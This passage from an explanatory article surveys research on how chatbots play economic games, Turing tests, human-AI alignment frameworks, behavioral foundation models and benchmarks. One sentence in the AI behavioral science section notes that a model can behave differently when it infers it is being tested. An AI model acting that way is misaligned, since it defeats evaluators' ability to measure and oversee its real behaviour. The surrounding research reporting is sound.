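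As responder, ChatGPT-4 had to name the lowest offer it would accept. Its most common answer was $1, which makes sense for a player who cares only about money, since $1 is better than nothing. Fewer than a fifth of people would accept so little. Its answers also clustered at $50, close to what people usually demand.

ChatGPT-4 did badly as the investor in the trust game. It usually invested $50 and never more, whereas people tend toward the extremes, and some invest everything. As the banker, it most often returned $100 of the $150 received from a $50 investment, which was the original sum plus half the profit. In the public goods game, both chatbots usually contributed half their money. Many people give, return or contribute nothing in these games, but neither chatbot ever did.

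In the bomb risk game, opening n boxes earns n × (100 − n) / 100 points on average. The average is highest, at 25 points, when a player opens 50 boxes. Both chatbots chose 50 more often than any other number. About 14% of the time, ChatGPT-4 opened the maximum of 99 boxes, a choice that earns about 1 point on average.

ChatGPT-4's worst result was in the prisoner's dilemma, where it cooperated in 91.7% of first rounds, compared with 45.1% for people. Because a narrow majority of people defect, the test counts defection as the human choice. ChatGPT-4 lost whenever it cooperated and the human defected, which happened 50.3% of the time (0.917 × 0.549). The 45% of people who cooperate would also fail by this standard.

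The abstract's claim that ChatGPT-4 is "statistically indistinguishable from a random human" is too strong, because ChatGPT-4 scored significantly better than a random human overall and far worse in two roles. A fairer summary is that most of its choices were common human choices.

### Framing and experience

Small changes to the instructions affected the chatbots, as they affect people. ChatGPT-3 gave an average of $35 as dictator, but $46 when the researchers asked it to explain its choice and $42 when they mentioned a game host. ChatGPT-4 gave $50 regardless. In the ultimatum game, ChatGPT-4 accepted $1 in most cases when told to act as a mathematician, but usually demanded $50 when told to act as a legislator. The default instructions told the chatbots to be "a helpful assistant", so some of their generosity may come from that role.

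Experience within a session also changed how the chatbots played. Both invested more in the trust game after playing the banker, and returned more as banker after playing the investor. After hitting a bomb, ChatGPT-3 became cautious, most often opening 25 boxes in the next round and 10 after a second explosion. The odds were the same each time, so the explosions gave it no reason to be more cautious. In every prisoner's dilemma session that ChatGPT-4 began by cooperating, it switched to defecting after the other player defected. By the third round, however, it was cooperating again in 25 of 30 sessions, even though the other player had kept defecting.

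Mei and colleagues describe the chatbots as acting "as if" they were learning. The models did not change, but the text they were responding to included the earlier rounds. The researchers call this part of their work far from systematic.

### Weighing two payoffs

The team then looked for a goal that would account for the choices. They supposed that each player tries to maximize

U = b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

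where b is a number from 0 to 1. A player with b = 1 is purely selfish, one with b = 0 cares only about the partner, and one with b = 0.5 maximizes the total. For each value of b, the researchers compared the value of every choice with that of the best available choice, assuming a typical human partner, and averaged the squared shortfall:

error = average of (1 − U(choice) / U(best))²

With b = 0.6, a dictator who keeps all $100 gets a value of 60, while one who splits it evenly gets 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 50. The error for the even split is (1 − 50/60)², or about 0.03. With b = 0.5, both choices are worth 50 and the error is zero.

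Averaged over all the games, the error was lowest at b = 0.5 for both chatbots and at b = 0.6 for people. The chatbots thus acted as if they cared equally about both payoffs. ChatGPT-4 fit this description best, and people, who vary more, fit it worst.

The method is biased toward a weight of 0.5. At that weight, every way of dividing a fixed sum has the same value, so anything a dictator or banker does counts as a perfect fit. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the formula ignores how the total is divided. They also tried a formula based on the square roots of the payoffs, which favors even splits, and the best weight for the chatbots was still about 0.5.

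The ultimatum game was an exception, with a best fit of b = 1, or pure selfishness. People often reject low offers, so a fair offer is also profitable. As proposer, ChatGPT-4 could expect about $46, compared with $34 for a human. Its even split in that game is therefore weak evidence of concern for the other player. The same split in the dictator game is much better evidence, because it cost ChatGPT-4 $50.

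### A test with human judges

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran a test much closer to Turing's original. In each of 1,023 games, a human judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to act as an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, and 36% of the time without that persona. GPT-4o without a persona was picked 21% of the time, about the same as ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, at 23%.

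These judges could ask follow-up questions and use what they knew about AI, which the scoring formula in Mei's test can't do. One judge decided that a witness was human because the witness didn't know something "any AI should know". But the judges mostly relied on style and the flow of the conversation, and short chats show little about what a model would do with money or power. Because the two tests measure different things, a model that passes one may fail the other.

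### Trust and later chatbots

Mei called the results "more optimistic than concerning" in *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans*, a 2024 interview published by his school, UMSI. He said they should increase people's trust in AI for tasks such as negotiation, dispute resolution and caregiving, because ChatGPT was more altruistic and cooperative than the average person. He saw its narrow range as a limitation for product design, policymaking and education, where the diversity of human preferences matters. He wanted future AI to represent the whole range of human behavior instead of an "average human", an aim he pursued in his later work on behavior models.

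His point about diversity follows from the data. Whether he is right about negotiation depends on the chatbot's role. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT-4's expected payoff was $205 and its partner's was $531, while two humans could expect $345 each. The higher total is good in a mediator, but ChatGPT-4's lower payoff for itself would be a drawback for a client it represented.

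Mei also told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that the games let researchers profile AI "through their actions, not just their words." This is only partly true, since the chatbots were describing what they would do with imaginary money. Jackson said in the same article that it was unclear how stable the behavior would be or how the bots would act in other situations.

Later studies support that caution. In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (2024), Mei and his team put five families of chatbots through the same games. The families differed from one another, and each covered only a small part of the range of human behavior. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that ChatGPT's trust in the trust game depended on its assigned persona. With an unselfish persona, its trust was similar to that in an earlier study of AI agents, but with a selfish persona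 or none it was much lower. Differences from people were also greater in repeated games than in single ones.

In the largest of these comparisons, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The generosity Mei's team found in 2023 was therefore a feature of particular models, and some later models were far less cooperative than people.

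Cooperation also changed between versions from the same company. It fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose in Google's Flash models from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. Affonso describes a 33-fold decline at OpenAI by comparing GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so cooperation depends on model size as well as generation.

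Another difference appeared in the last round of a game, when a player who defects can't be punished. Only 10% to 20% of people still cooperate then, but Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and in none of the last ones. Mei's test scored only the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, so it would have missed this difference. Affonso's estimates for individual frontier models are rough, because most of these models played each game only once against each opponent, but a drop from 87% to zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

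## Human-AI alignment and models of human behavior

The game studies measured how closely chatbots' choices resemble people's, whereas "alignment" in AI research usually means getting AI systems to act on human goals and values. From 2024, Mei worked on both problems. He advised a large review of alignment research, and his group at Michigan trained and tested language models that predict what people do.

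### Alignment in two directions

Hua Shen, then at Michigan, led the 24-author review *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024). It criticizes most researchers for treating alignment as a one-way process that ends once the AI fits a chosen set of values. But people change as they use AI. Writing assistants, for example, changed how people write and how they see their own writing, which in turn changed what they needed from the next assistant. Mei was one of eight advisors on the project, so the paper is better evidence of views he was willing to endorse than of his own ideas.

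The team began with 34,213 publications in machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction, dated January 2019 to January 2024. They used keywords and selection criteria to narrow these to 411. Thirteen researchers coded the papers by which parts of the problem each one addressed, and built the framework from those codes. The framework has two directions, each with two main questions.

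| Direction | Question | Examples of research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Align AI to humans | Which values matter, and how do people specify them? | Ranking a model's answers, writing down principles, inferring values from the options a user discards |
| Align AI to humans | How can developers build the values into AI? | Training on human feedback, customizing a model for one community |
| Align humans to AI | How do people learn to understand and criticize AI? | Courses in AI literacy, explanations of AI decisions, audits |
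| Align humans to AI | How do people and society change what they do? | Dividing work with an AI partner, learning from AI tutors, regulation |

Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Alignment*, a conference tutorial, count 11 smaller questions and 27 dimensions under these four.

Shen and her co-authors also decided in the review that AI should be aligned with values, so that an aligned system does what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it. They chose values over instructions because nobody can spell out everything they care about, and over the preferences people reveal through their behavior because people often prefer things that harm them. Because groups disagree about what people ought to do, they wanted AI to reflect many sets of values instead of one.

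They sorted the values in the literature using Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, added categories for what people want from AI as a tool, and ended up with 69 examples. None of the 411 papers studied loyalty or protecting the environment. Researchers mostly learned people's values from explicit feedback such as ratings, and they tested models automatically far more often than with people. On the human side, many studies explained individual AI decisions, but few taught the general skills needed to use and question AI. Most also assumed that the AI was less capable than the person using it, which has become a less accurate assumption.

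The recommendations address three problems, ranging from near-term to long-term. To specify values more fully, Shen and colleagues suggested democratic methods for combining different people's values, and interfaces that draw out values in conversation. To keep up as people and AI change each other, they recommended models that developers can keep updating, and tools that help people check work they couldn't do themselves. To keep control of more autonomous systems, they proposed ways for operators to halt or redirect them, along with live monitoring and practice in intervening. They did not test any of these proposals in the review.

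One objection to "aligning humans to AI" is that it can give companies an excuse not to fix biased tools. If a company's hiring tool is biased, training recruiters to work around the bias is cheaper than fixing the tool, and a theory that counts the training as alignment gives the company that excuse. One passage in the review comes close to this when it recommends that people adjust how much confidence they place in an AI that is not aligned with them.

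Shen and colleagues' definition of adapting to AI includes critiquing it as well as understanding and collaborating with it, and the research they place under this heading includes audits, regulation and deciding not to use a system at all. Adjusting confidence means trusting a system as far as its track record deserves, which for the hiring tool would mean trusting it less. They also still expect AI to be fitted to people. This answers the objection that people are supposed to submit to the machine. It doesn't settle who should change when either side could, or who should pay for the change, since an audit by users, for example, costs the developer nothing.

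In *Position*, written for the NeurIPS conference, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) recast the review as a call for researchers to state openly what they mean by alignment. The framework is the same, but the abstract now uses the gentler "aligning humans with AI" where the earlier one had "to AI". Shen has continued the project without Mei in workshops, including one that Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) described in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* as about how people and AI "co-adapt".

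### AI behavioral science

Mei helped define a field called AI behavioral science. He co-organized a workshop on it at the KDD conference in 2024, and another workshop at Stanford in spring 2025 led to a joint agenda. *AI Behavioral Science* (Jackson, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into three areas. Mei was one of its five co-first authors.

One area of this research studies AI with the methods used to study people. Companies keep their models' code and training data secret, so outsiders can often study only the models' behavior, much as economists infer what people want from what they buy. The 2024 Turing test is an example. The latest draft, from November 2026, explains why such tests are difficult. A model can give different answers to the same question, so researchers should report the whole spread of answers, not only the most common one. The wording of a question affects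 the answer, so they should try many wordings. The company can change or withdraw the model between tests. A model can also behave differently when it infers that it is being tested, and its training data may include published studies of the games used to test it. All of these problems apply to the 2024 study, which tried only a few changes of wording.

Mei has also written about using AI to study people. A researcher can simulate an interview in seconds for pennies, but simulated people often vary less than real ones, and their errors can be hard to notice. In one experiment that Mei and his co-authors cite, a language model given a high price for a product also treated competitors' prices as high, so a test meant to vary one price varied both. They recommend checking simulations against human results that the model has not been given. When a group is too hard to reach for such a check,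 they would treat a simulated result only as a hypothesis.

The remaining area is how people and AI affect each other, from a doctor relying on a model's advice to AI's effect on wages across an economy. It overlaps with the human side of the bidirectional framework but includes more economics. For example, the companies that design online platforms have little reason to consider the harm that bad information does to everyone else.

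*AI Behavioral Science* also contains some of the strongest language on risk that Mei has signed. It mentions "doomsday scenarios that one cannot ignore" and unexpected coordination among swarms of AI agents. It describes behavioral tests as a tool for regulators, and says that safe deployment could involve limits on how people use AI and perhaps on training data. These are joint positions, so they don't show what Mei himself thinks about catastrophic risk or about how strictly governments should regulate AI. His optimism in 2024 was about the chatbots' results in the games.

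MobLab helped pay for the Stanford workshop. The November 2026 draft acknowledges the money but declares no competing interests, although Mei and Jackson had disclosed their stakes in the company in another paper two months earlier.

### Be.FM and BehaviorBench

In 2025 Mei's group released Be.FM, a behavioral foundation model, which is a language model trained further on records of human behavior to predict how people behave. The training data came from economic games, personality surveys and the research literature on behavior. According to *AI Behavioral Science*, Be.FM reproduces the spread of human choices in the games it was trained on. It also did well on harder tests with data it had not seen, which involved predicting personality and demographic traits and reasoning about the steps of a research project.

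The group then built a benchmark for models of this kind. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, describe human behavior as a conditional probability,

p(y | x, c; K)

where y is what a person does, x is the person's traits, c is the situation and K is knowledge of behavioral science. Of the 12 tasks, six ask a model to predict y, such as a player's next move or a missing survey answer. Three run the other way and ask for x, for example a person's age from their personality scores. Two test K, with economics contest questions and the steps of recent research papers. In the last task the model plays for itself. The game data are 12,685 choices by 6,279 MobLab players, and the survey data are 6,000 answers from 1,886 people.

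Nine of the tasks have a distributional score, which measures whether a model's answers have the same spread as a population's. Eleven have an individual score, which for the prediction tasks measures whether the model is right about each person. The two scores can conflict. Suppose a third of people give away nothing, a third give $25 and a third give $50. A model that predicts $25 for everybody is off by an average of $16.67 per person. A model that guesses at random in the human proportions is off by an average of $22.22, but its answers have the same distribution as people's. BehaviorBench measures the gap between distributions by the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is $16.67 for the constant guess and zero for the random one.

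Huang and her co-authors tested 20 models, the newest from July 2026. Be.FM was not among them. They ranked the models by the share of other models each one beat on a task, averaged across tasks. Centaur-70B, which another group trained on psychology experiments, is the clearest example of the conflict. The table compares it with the four models that did best on individuals. "Spread" is the standard deviation of a model's answers divided by that of people's answers, so 1 is ideal. "Error in the average" is the distance between the model's average answer and the human average, in human standard deviations.

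| Model | Individual rank | Distributional rank | Spread | Error in the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 4 | 11 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Centaur-70B | 18 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.38 |

The leading general-purpose models that the team measured have only 0.53 to 0.70 of the human spread, so the problem that Mei noticed in ChatGPT in 2023 persists in much stronger models. Huang and colleagues conclude that behavioral foundation models preserve diversity better, but they report the spread only for Centaur. Centaur's low individual rank is partly due to tasks that have little to do with predicting people, such as economics contest questions, where it got 38% right and the best models got 96%.

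No model did well in absolute terms. The best one correctly predicted 32.4% of survey answers from a person's demographics, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options. When models were given all of a person's other answers, the best score was 49%. The smallest average error in predicting a player's next move, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 17.7. On the distributional tasks, the best model's distance from the human data was on average 4.6 times the distance the researchers got by resampling the human data.

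In the beauty contest, the task in which models play for themselves, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the group's average wins. If the others pick at random, their average is about 50 and the best choice is about 33. If they all work that out and pick 33, the best choice is 22, and so on toward zero. Winning depends on guessing how far other people will reason. The best models won 17% of their sessions against recorded choices by human players. Huang and her co-authors consider this a weak result, but whether it is weak depends on the size of the groups, since an average player in a group of ten would win only 10% of the time.

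They then trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, on 649,394 examples of behavioral data. Distributional scores improved by 46% to 63%, and individual scores by 4.0% to 12.3%. The difference makes sense because matching a population requires knowing only how common each choice is in a given situation, while predicting one person requires knowing how that person differs from the rest. Both scores rose together, so a model can improve on one without getting worse on the other. The training examples were separate from the test questions but came from the same sources, including MobLab's games. The gains therefore show that the models can predict new people in familiar settings, but not that they can predict behavior in a new setting.

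### What alignment training does to prediction

One possible reason for the narrow spread is the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers take a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it to give answers that people approve of. But people don't always behave in the ways they approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with their aligned versions in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. Tennenholtz also co-wrote *AI Behavioral Science*.

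The researchers used 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and two repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model the history of a game up to a person's decision and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. If "accept" had a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.2, for example, they scaled these to 0.75 and 0.25. They then measured how well the probabilities correlated with what people did. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. It still did better about five times as often as the other version when both got exactly the same prompt, so the format of the questions doesn't explain the result.

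However, the aligned models won about four times as often in single-round games and about twice as often in choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people should act and how they do act. In a simple game with no history, people stay fairly close to the theoretical recommendation. After several rounds, they retaliate, return favors and hold grudges, and a model trained on approved answers underestimates this.

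The 213 to 22 result is less uniform than it looks, because 97 of the comparisons involve one family of models, Qwen, although base models also won the majority in the other large families. It also doesn't directly test spread, since a model's predictions can rise and fall with people's choices and still vary too little. But it does expose a tension between Mei's two projects, because the bidirectional review defined alignment by what people ought to do, while Be.FM and BehaviorBench are about what they actually do. A company that wants a fair-minded assistant probably needs a different model from a researcher who wants to simulate a stubborn negotiator realistically.

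### Type vectors

Be.FM changes a model by training it. In their 2026 work on type vectors, Jackson and colleagues, with Mei as the last of five authors, changed only the model's instructions. A type vector is a short list of numbers, each giving the strength of one trait. If the traits are altruism and risk aversion, the vector (2, 4) is written into the instructions as a description of the player the model is to be, with "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5." The researchers add the rules of a game and ask the model to choose. They vary the numbers and traits until the model's choices come as close as possible to those of real people. Two traits with five levels each allow 25 types, and five traits allow 3,125.

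The method is appealing because the same vector works in any situation that a researcher can describe in words. An economist's formula for fairness in bargaining can't be used to predict how many boxes a player will open in the bomb game, but a model given a risk aversion score of 4 can play both the bargaining game and the bomb game.

The team tested five traits on 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten game roles. Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were enough to match human behavior closely. Altruism also worked well in games where one player's choice affects another's payoff.

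Matching one person across several games is harder than matching a crowd in each game separately, because a single vector has to account for all of that person's choices. The researchers tried to match individuals using data from 1,734 people who had each played at least five roles. Some people needed only one or two traits and others needed more. The best vectors fell into fewer than a dozen clusters, such as strategic players who seek risk and cautious players who care about fairness. No cluster was both highly strategic and highly risk-averse. The researchers also left out one game and predicted each person's choices in it from their vector. For almost everyone, these predictions compared well with those of machine learning models trained on that game.

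Three numbers can account for human behavior here only when combined with a language model that has learned from an enormous amount of writing about people, probably including studies of these same games. Jackson and colleagues accept that this part of the method is a black box. They do not claim that people are simple, and they describe three traits as an upper bound for these ten roles, since fewer might be enough if they were better chosen.

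They also warn that a good fit doesn't establish what motivates people or how they reason. The vector shows which instructions make a model act like a given person, but different motives could produce the same choices. A student whose best match is low in trust may distrust the other player, but may also have misread the rules or not cared about a classroom game.
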